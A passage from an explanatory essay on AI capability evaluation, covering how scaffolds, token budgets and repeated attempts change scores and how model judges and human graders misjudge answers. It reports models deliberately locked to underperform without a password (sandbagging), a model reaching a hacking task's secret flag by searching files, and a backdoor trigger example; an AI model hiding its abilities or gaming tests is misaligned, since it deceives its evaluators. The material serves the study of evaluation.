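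The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a fault in the software connecting the scaffolds to the models. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two elaborate scaffolds, which were also the better ones for this model. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores would have missed half the difference. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so how the scaffolds organised the steps may not explain the whole gap.

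Several of the predictions Starace registered in advance were wrong. One was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but at the harder level Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the two smaller Claude models did. Another was that planning first would help with tasks that involved reading files, and it didn't. If someone who has studied scaffolds closely can't predict which will suit a model, evaluators probably have to find out by trial and error.

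Sometimes a better scaffold makes no difference. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. Some people suspected that these understated what models could do, since AI companies have worked hard on their own coding tools. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a check that compared two models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time they take a skilled person.

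Opus 4.5 did no better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with the ReAct scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. OpenAI's Codex came out ahead of METR's usual scaffold for GPT-5 only 14.5% of the time. One possible reason is that people normally check in on these tools as they work, while METR's models had to work alone. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply.

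This is reassuring about METR's measurements of those two models, but METR's own scaffolds were already good, so it doesn't show that scaffolds rarely matter. The large gaps arise when the initial elicitation is poor, as with Meta's prompt. Starace cites a software test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks with low-effort elicitation and 62.2% with high-effort.

### Stopping the model too early

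Testers also have to decide when to stop. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that about 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks were solvable only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, with less than 30 million.

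Low token limits affect long tasks the most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, and those that take an hour need millions. A low limit therefore gives models a full attempt at short tasks but cuts them off partway through long ones, making them look unable to do long tasks.

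AISI estimated that the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the low limit also made progress look slower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that scores rose by a similar amount each time researchers multiplied the token budget by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

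Larger token budgets have not helped everywhere. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Even on software tasks, the gain can be small. When METR raised the limit for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed, possibly because the lower limit was already generous.

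### Repeated attempts

Testers can also spend a budget on separate attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed, because it expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised much higher.

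Applying the formula to the average score on a whole test gives a figure that is too high. On a second part of Meta's test, which involves more complicated memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.36 with one attempt in Naptime. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 0.99. The actual score was 0.69, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and extra attempts add little in either case.

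Whether the best of several attempts counts as a capability depends on how the model will be used. A hacker who needs a program to crash can see which attempt worked, so nine failures out of ten may not matter, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which is right. Failed attempts could also have consequences, such as alerting a security team.

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its published score. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores could be accurate for different numbers of attempts, so neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know how many attempts the model had.

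### One model with two scores

The same article includes a widely cited comparison of two evaluators. They used RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research engineering tasks, on which the model's starting solution scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. On a subset of the tasks, METR got the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score 0.51, while Anthropic got it to score 0.21. Anthropic's newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 when Anthropic tested it. Changing the evaluator seems to have affected the score ten times as much (0.30) as changing the model (0.03).

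Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks and warned that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. The 0.30 difference could therefore come partly from the modified tasks or the infrastructure. The article attributes it to worse elicitation, but calls this an assumption and allows that there may have been a good reason.

Anthropic's staff generally took care in tests like these, giving the model tools, studying its failures and rewriting the prompts to address them. If their elicitation really was much weaker than METR's, a company can know its own model well and still elicit less from it than a specialist evaluator does. METR probably had an advantage because it had designed the tasks. The conclusion about safety might have been the same either way, since 0.51 is also well below the expert score.

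### Mistaking luck for ability

Evaluators who work hard at elicitation can also overestimate a model's ability. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's real success rate is 50% with every prompt. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of the 20 scores averages about 59%. A tester who reports only that score will therefore overstate the model's success rate by about 9 points on average.

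When a tester picks the luckiest prompt, the extra points will disappear on new questions. This differs from giving a model ten attempts at each task and counting any success, because each success is then a real solution that somebody could use.

Measures of the elicitation gap can have the same fault. Starace's gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so it can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the gap would still average about 5 points, close to the 4 and 6 points Starace found for GPT-5.5 at the two levels. Random error of this size could not produce the 28-point gap for Opus.

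The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point that evaluators explore freely on two to five questions, adjust their methods on 70–80% of the rest, and keep the other 20–30% unseen until the final score. The network, which brings together public bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

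Keeping questions back for the final score removes the upward bias from the estimate but makes it much less precise. With only 25 questions kept back, the score of a model with a 50% success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from chance alone. The network suggests that the proportions can change when there are plenty of questions.

Models can also get high scores by finding a shortcut. Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs in the second part of Meta's test crashed on almost any unexpected character, which was much easier than exploiting the intended flaw. After they fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. In one of Anthropic's hacking challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the computer's files and found the secret text that was supposed to prove it had broken in. Strong elicitation makes these false alarms more likely, because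 a model with more tools and more attempts has more chances to find a shortcut.

It can also be unclear which moment of a run to score. Anthropic asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to speed up some training code and recorded the model's greatest speed-up at any point in the run. In one run, the code reached more than seven times its original speed, compared with about four times for the expert solution. The model then broke its working version and finished with code slower than the original. Someone supervising the model could have saved the fast version, but without supervision the run would have been a failure.

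### The UK protocol

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and says that methods that work for one model or task often transfer poorly to another. To try to make this work more systematic, the institute gives its researchers a checklist. They first establish a baseline to measure improvement against and decide what type of analysis to do. They run a small pilot before the full experiment, and keep tuning data separate from test data.

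Under the checklist, researchers also look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. They record both what worked and what didn't. The institute says it does this to avoid duplicated effort, but the record also protects against the selection problem above, because readers can better judge the best prompt when they know how many others did worse.

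AISI also uses elicitation to imitate particular kinds of attacker, who differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A test that gives the model a debugger and 50 million tokens may show what a well-funded group could do but overstate what a teenager could. This makes "achievable conditions" in the definition of a capability more concrete, because the evaluator has to say who could achieve them.

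After completing the protocol, researchers can't tell how much of the model's ability remains hidden. They can show that a technique improved on the baseline, but they have no list of the model's true abilities to compare the result with.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by hiding a known ability and then checking which methods recover it. Researchers trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Because they knew the password, they knew what each model could really do. They also used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing, to make a version whose hidden ability was harder to recover.

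They then tried to recover the abilities without the password, using prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal signals while it works), and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. Combining methods tended to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

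The coding result is more worrying for evaluators, because a team that had only tried prompts would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't do the task. Many outside evaluators are limited to prompts because they can't retrain a company's model.

The experiment may not represent natural gaps well. The researchers deliberately locked the ability, whereas a model that fails because it lacks a debugger has no lock to remove. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that such experiments can only test for abilities that somebody has already seen. The most important hidden abilities may be ones that nobody has managed to draw out, which these experiments would miss.

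### What training cannot draw out

Fine-tuning rewards some behaviour over other behaviour, so someone or something has to supply the reward. Redwood Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, argues that this limits what training can reveal. Training fails if the people grading the model's answers can't tell its best work from worse work, or if the people providing examples for it to imitate can't match what the model could do.

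A small calculation shows why grading matters. Suppose a model uses an excellent strategy in a share *q* of its attempts and an ordinary one in the rest. Graders approve the excellent strategy with probability *a* and the ordinary one with probability *b*. The average reward is

qa + (1 − q)b

Using the excellent strategy more often raises the reward only if *a* is greater than *b*. If graders can't tell the two strategies apart, training doesn't favor the better one. If the excellent strategy looks like a mistake to them, they approve it less often and training eliminates it. If Dunning's participants, who gave perfect scorers 12 or 13 out of 20, had been the graders, they would have trained the model to make their own mistakes.

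Training a model to imitate human examples may also fail to bring out its full capabilities. Redwood Research points out that AI models working on RE-Bench check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. A model trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that suits it better. Models may also have narrow advantages that people wouldn't think to demonstrate, such as identifying the author of an anonymous account from their writing style.

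Redwood Research also gives reasons to think the problem is limited. A person can spend a week examining something a model produced in five minutes, so graders may keep up with models somewhat better than they are. Graders also don't need to understand a strategy if they can check its result automatically. For example, Naptime could reward a model for crashing a program even if no one knew how the model had done it.

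The reason an ability is hidden also matters. Refusing a request is a simple habit that a few training examples can remove. The examples probably don't need to be better than the model's own best work, because they only have to get the model to try. The argument seems strongest for abilities that a model doesn't already use in another setting and whose results nobody can check.

Fine-tuning can cause false alarms too, by teaching the model a new ability. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to misbehave whenever it sees the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn that, so success after such training is weak evidence of what the model could do before. Evaluators can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then the training may not draw out the ability they are looking for.

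### Old models in new papers

Readers can also underestimate AI because researchers tested an old or cheap model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. They compared the tested models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. For this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

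In the 12,668 papers they could score this way, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date. If the researchers tested their models earlier than estimated, the best available model would have been weaker and the true gap smaller. In the 746 papers that stated the date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may have had more careful authors, so the smaller figure may not hold for the rest.

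A paper can also be accurate when the model it tested is well behind the best one. It can correctly report that GPT-4o mini failed at a medical task, and a better model might have failed too. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point and did not rerun any of the experiments. Readers make a mistake when they treat a result about one model as a result about AI in general, and about half of the abstracts encourage this by drawing conclusions about "AI" as a category.

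Most of this comes from comparing different models, so it isn't an elicitation gap in the usual sense. But the papers often leave out the settings as well. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. Several modest shortfalls can add up. If nine settings each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. In practice the effects aren't independent, since a model with plenty of time to reason may manage without some of its tools.

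### How much is ignorance?

Some evaluators don't know the subject being tested, such as a tester who has never searched for a security flaw. Others know the subject but not how to get good work out of a language model. Only the first group lacks the ability being tested, and most of the measured gaps don't show which problem caused them.

Glazunov and Brand's work suggests that security skill and general knowledge of how to prompt models both matter. They gave the model a debugger and a code browser because human security researchers use these tools, so their own skill helped them see what the model needed. Letting the model reason in writing required no knowledge of security, and researchers had published evidence two years earlier that it helps. Meta's designers may have known this and still preferred a short answer that a computer could score easily. Nobody ran Naptime with the reasoning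 but without the security tools, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Some gaps result more from limited budgets than from ignorance, and spending more may be enough to raise the score. Before paying for more tokens, AISI's researchers presumably knew that models might do better with them. The network's guidance notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but it doesn't specify which steps they should prioritize.

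Outside evaluators are also limited by their access to a model. They may know that fine-tuning would help but have no way to do it. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. Refusals can also hide an ability, because a model trained to turn down dangerous requests may decline a test question it could answer. Anthropic dealt with this by testing versions of its model without the training to refuse. A test with refusals left in place measures what an ordinary user would get, but it may miss what someone could get by breaking the safeguards.

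Incentives could make a company's elicitation either weaker or stronger. A company that must add expensive safeguards if its model turns out to be dangerous has a reason not to look too hard, but it also has a strong reason to get high scores on the tests it advertises. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies keep most of their elicitation hidden and that no one holds them accountable for its quality. This makes it hard to tell whether a company elicited poorly because it didn't try hard enough or because it didn't know how to do better. Models might also underperform on purpose, but all the gaps described here can be explained without that.

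To separate these causes, researchers could give several teams the same model and the same tasks. Some teams would include experts in the subject, some would include experts in elicitation, and others would have both or neither. All of them would have the same access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the researchers would pay them for the score on questions they hadn't seen. Half of the teams of each kind would get a small budget and half a large one. Invented results for two kinds of team show how to read such an experiment:

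| Team | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 20% | 45% |
| Both kinds of expert | 50% | 60% |

The total gap is 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Expertise adds 30 points when the budget is small but only 15 when it is large, because a larger budget lets the team without experts find some of the same methods by trial and error. The share of the gap caused by lack of expertise would therefore depend on the budget. Comparing teams that have only one kind of expert would show whether knowing the subject or knowing the models matters more.

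In a cheaper version, two evaluators that have already reported different scores, such as Anthropic and METR, would each run the other's set-up on identical tasks at its original cost. If Anthropic's score rose to METR's level without extra tokens or attempts, that would show Anthropic had lacked METR's method. Finding the method would still have cost money, because it takes time. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others it tested.

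An evaluator doesn't always need to know the best method for eliciting a capability. Redwood Research argues that if the worry is misuse, evaluators only need to be better at using the model than the people who might misuse it. A team of 100 full-time evaluators would probably get more out of a model than a lone terrorist could. But this advantage can disappear once a model is released for anyone to download, because the company can't take it back and people may later find better ways to use it than the evaluators knew.

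## Scoring answers one could not have produced

After a team has elicited a model's best work, someone still has to decide which of its answers are right, and that grader may be unable to answer the questions. This is less of a problem for questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

### When checking is easier than producing

Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid by making sure that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Filling in the same grid might take them hours. Similarly, someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try 22 primes before reaching 83, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right.

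Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most computer scientists believe NP also contains harder problems. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) goes further and calls producing a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. For problems in NP, that would require a proof that P and NP differ, which nobody has found.

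Sudokus and factorisations are easy to check because precise rules define a solution and the answer contains everything the checker needs. A claim that a sudoku has no solution is harder to check because it comes with no completed grid. To check that a chess move is the best one available, a player has to analyse the position about as deeply as the person who chose it. If a student answers a long word problem with just "42", a grader without an answer key usually has to work through the problem.

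Facts are different again, since no rule connects Paris with France. People often recognise a name on a list even when they couldn't have recalled it, and language models seem to do something similar. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight small open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could give the right answer. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged their recall more than their recognition.

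A model can therefore sometimes correctly grade a factual answer that it couldn't have supplied. But when Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer to the same question, the models gave the new answer and yet accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A grader like this would raise false alarms by passing outdated answers.

### How a weak grader distorts a score

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. A grader accepts a share *t* of its right answers and rejects a share *n* of its wrong ones. The model's measured accuracy is then

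at + (1 − a)(1 − n)

The first term represents the right answers the grader accepts, and the second represents the wrong answers it accepts. In signal detection theory, *t* is the hit rate and 1 − *n* is the false-alarm rate.

If *t* and *n* are both 0.7, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 38%. The strong model looks weaker than it is and the weak one looks stronger. Graders who lean one way produce different distortions:

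| Grader | t | n | True 80% reads as | True 20% reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.70 | 0.70 | 62% | 38% |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.95 | 49% | 16% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 86% | 59% |

All three graders make the two models look more alike. The measured gap is the true gap of 60 points multiplied by *t* + *n* − 1, which is 24 points with the even-handed grader, 33 with the strict one and 27 with the lenient one.

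By the same formula, measured and true accuracy are equal when *a* is (1 − *n*)/(2 − *t* − *n*), which is 50% for the even-handed grader, 11% for the strict one and 91% for the lenient one. Graders overrate models below that level and underrate models above it. Even the lenient grader underrates a model that is nearly always right, because a perfect model has no wrong answers for the grader to accept and so scores *t*. The people who marked down perfect logic tests in Dunning's experiment had a *t* of a little over 0.6.

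An evaluator who knows *t* and *n* can calculate the true accuracy by adding *n* − 1 to the measured accuracy and dividing the result by *t* + *n* − 1, so 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.3)/0.4 = 80%. The division also magnifies chance errors. With 100 questions, it increases the standard error from about 5 points to about 12. A more serious problem is that *t* and *n* have to be the same for the models being compared, and experiments with AI graders suggest that they often aren't.

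### Model judges that do not know the answer

Developers often use one AI model, called a model judge, to grade another's answers. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) tested whether such judges can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Six models each answered 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a common chatbot test, and 160 new questions about business and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses against a correct answer that a person had written or corrected. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

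Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they marked a single response right or wrong. In the other, they chose the better of two responses, only one of which was right. They judged with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human answer as the reference.

The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

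κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. GPT-4o, one of the strongest judges, had these results:

| Reference answer | Choosing between two: could answer | Choosing between two: could not | Marking one: could answer | Marking one: could not |
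|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Human | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

When GPT-4o used its own answers to choose between two responses, it was close to guessing on the questions it had got wrong, even though kappa over all the questions was a seemingly respectable 0.64. An evaluator most needs help with the questions it gets wrong, since those are where a stronger model outperforms it.

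The last row suggests that GPT-4o struggled as a judge mainly because it didn't know the answers. A reference answer would have helped less if the responses or questions had been hard to understand. However, the agreement may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the analysts had the same reference answers, and a mistake in one would have misled them and the judge in the same way.

A good reference answer can improve grading more than a better judge can. When marking one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more when it had the human answers (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). When choosing between two responses, GPT-4o still agreed with them more (0.64 against 0.56). Reference answers written by GPT-4o and checked by people worked about as well as human ones.

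Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges deliberately wrong reference answers. The judges then rejected a large share of right answers (misses). A wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one taken from another question, presumably because the judges could see that the irrelevant one didn't apply. In a few cases, a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

The judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no human reference. A judge that relies on its own mistaken answer is like the eight students who had the wrong Wason rule.

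### Hard problems and strong answerers

Judging an answer gets harder as the problem gets more difficult and as whoever answered it gets more skilled. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *Variation in Verification*. They gave 15 models about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning with known answers. Each model tried each problem 64 times, and the researchers rated a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The same models then judged a sample of the responses without seeing the correct answers.

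Judges rejected correct responses more often as problems got harder, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. The wrongful rejections increased partly because judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as Dunning thought his logic graders did. The researchers had another model read the judges' reasoning, and it found solving mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, so most of these rejections had some other cause.

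The answerer's skill mainly affected how accurately judges assessed wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer looks like a right one and the judge may accept it, an error known as a false alarm.

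Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so they may share some blind spots, which could exaggerate the drop from 68% to 17%. But Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency with nearly all the judges.

The drop matters when evaluators compare models. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers from each. If it rejects 68% of the first model's wrong answers and 17% of the second's, the first scores 67% and the second scores 87%. An evaluator would conclude that the second model was far more accurate, although the two were equally accurate and the second's mistakes were just better written. No single correction for *t* and *n* would fix this, because *n* differs between the two models.

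Overall, better solvers were better judges, and on problems of medium difficulty the correlation was above 0.9. On hard problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, the correlation mostly disappeared. In maths, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and in the other two subjects more capable judges did no better. Most of these models were small and all are now old, so today's judges would find many of the same problems easy. The pattern may still hold for problems that are hard for today's models.

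### Reading a proof step by step

Proofs are harder to mark than other maths problems because they have no final answer to compare with a key. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions, in numbered steps, to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians who had the official solutions spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 responses, and judged 58% of the steps correct. They marked a step wrong if it was poorly justified or relied on an earlier mistake.

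The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps without the official solutions. The best, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and wrong steps) of 87%. Weak judges accepted almost everything. GPT-4.1's published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, it would mark 93% of the steps as correct, when only 58% were. When judging whole solutions, it would have passed about 80% of the faulty ones.

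Some of the wrong steps that judges accepted may have followed correctly from an earlier mistake, but the mathematicians still marked those steps wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because weak judges also did badly when they only had to find the first mistake.

One of the accepted mistakes shows that these judges can overlook omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that something held in general but proved it for only one value, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B passed the step without mentioning the gap. Nothing in the step was false by itself, but it left out the rest of the proof. People also have trouble noticing omissions, as the Boggle players did with the words they had missed.

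These results loosely fit the earlier conjecture that graders who compare answers with their own tend towards misses, while graders who look for faults tend towards false alarms. Zhou's judges often compared final answers and missed correct ones on hard problems. Pandit's judges checked each step for mistakes and mostly raised false alarms. However, the two studies used different models and problems, and Zhou's judges also accepted many wrong answers from strong models.

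More thorough checking can help. When the open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer before judging, its score on a measure that penalises lopsided judges rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote of many quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. Judges evidently need elicitation too, and a team that runs a model judge on its lowest reasoning setting may get many avoidable false alarms.

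Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving. They had the three models grade their own solutions, and on nearly every problem a model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a reason to be optimistic about using a judge weaker than the model it checks.

That comparison sets a low bar. A judge that accepted every step would get the same score as the solver, and one that rejected just two wrong steps and one right one would beat it. Even tossing a coin for each step would, on average, beat the solver on any problem where fewer than half of the steps were right. GPT-5's 87% is better evidence that checking a proof can be manageable, but GPT-5 was also one of the best solvers.

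### Judging research proposals

Graders of research proposals have neither an answer key nor a proof to follow. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge such proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of proposals for safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which they had strong preferences. The paper estimates that another experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, that score has a standard error of about 5 points, so Fable 5 did clearly worse than the researchers and may have done little better than guessing.

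This matters because, as Baig and colleagues explain, automating safety research will require models to do well at tasks that are hard to verify, including evaluating research ideas. A model that can carry out a research plan but can't tell a good plan from a bad one would need people to choose its plans.

A low score on TASTE shows that a model disagrees with experts, which doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. If the experts' preferences matched how the research would turn out only 70% of the time, a perfect judge of outcomes would score only 70%. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites work in which judgements of research ideas often flipped once someone had carried them out. The experts' discussions may also have increased their agreement without making their judgements more accurate. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges in *TASTE* didn't have enough resources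 to form a considered opinion.

One way around this is to score judges by outcomes. *The Tasteful Agent* describes a test built from long tasks that AI agents had already attempted. At a point where the agent could have gone two ways, the judge picks one, and the recorded outcomes show which was better. The researchers used this kind of judgement to train an adviser model, whose advice raised another model's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. So the judgements were useful for the task, whether or not experts would have agreed with them. Outcomes are harder to obtain for a three-year research programme.

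A well-presented proposal may also mislead graders. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower overall. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. A grader who can judge only presentation would therefore tend to raise a false alarm by overrating the AI proposals.

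### Readers and experts

People also grade models' answers, and those who know the subject often give different verdicts from those who don't. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers and three AI models to write short passages in the style of famous authors. Nearly all the writers came from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who or what had written them, and the writers never judged their own work. For each pair, the researchers took the majority verdict of three writers and, separately, of five lay readers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each group's majority thought the human passage was better written.

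| Source of the AI passages | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and 20 sample excerpts | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books | 37.8% | 31.1% |

In the first comparison, the experts clearly preferred the human writing, while the lay readers' 44% is close enough to half that it could be due to chance. The experts also agreed with one another much more (kappas of 0.41 to 0.67) than the lay readers did (0.07 to 0.22). Lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in a passage written in the style of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences.

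Davidson and colleagues point out that people can recognise Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to reproduce it. The lay readers' judgements suggest that recognising quality also takes some skill, at least when the alternative is fluent. Whether the lay readers were mistaken depends on what the evaluator wants to know. They will raise false alarms if the question is whether a model can satisfy a literary editor, but they may be better judges than the experts of whether it can write something the public enjoys.

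After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing. The experts' first verdict was probably right about the passages they read, but it would have been wrong about what the technology could do. The error would have come from elicitation, since graders can't give credit for a passage the model hasn't written. The fine-tuning may also have taught GPT-4o something new, because the training data included whole books by the writers the model was imitating.

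Experts don't always agree as closely as the writers did. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models did better work when given a collection of research instructions from AIPOCH, the company the researchers work for. Two experts rated 21 AI-written analyses on a lung cancer question using a seven-point scale, without knowing which system had produced each. The instructions raised the average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 points.

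The experts' ratings of the analyses had an intraclass correlation of −0.15. This statistic is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when differences between the items explain none of the variation in ratings. The analyses may have been so similar in quality that there was little for the experts to agree on. Either way, this disagreement is noise, which can hide a real difference between two systems but doesn't generally favour either misses or false alarms.

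Yao and colleagues also had people with a general biomedical background rate the analyses. These raters scored Kimi K2.6's analyses 1.68 points higher when the model had the extra instructions, while the experts saw no difference on average. The researchers suggest that the instructions improved how the analyses read but not their substance. If so, the less expert raters' higher scores were a false alarm, but the comparison involved only three analyses.

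Written standards may make experts more consistent. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviewed experts on news, turned their reasoning into detailed rules and had other experts apply them. The experts' agreement was between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Deciding whether a news source is reliable is probably easier than judging an analysis of a cancer data set. Shared rules can also lead everyone to make the same mistake, so agreement shows only that the experts applied the rules similarly.

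Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts' intuition is trustworthy when their field has stable patterns and they have had long practice with feedback. Someone who assesses research proposals and rarely finds out what became of them lacks that feedback, unlike a doctor who learns each week which diagnoses were right. This may help explain why even confident experts agree only 77% of the time.

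Tired or overloaded graders may pass wrong answers that look right. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) had people assess several chatbots' answers over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The assessors often conflated separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the material became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure and passed well-written wrong answers, which count as false alarms. The researchers changed the rating forms as well as the tasks between rounds, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from harder tasks.

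### Faulty answer keys

With an answer key, a grader can check answers it could not have produced, but the key itself may be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues used 40 MT-Bench questions with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of those answers were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference answer was 0 because of a sign error, so a grader who relied on it would have rejected every correct answer.

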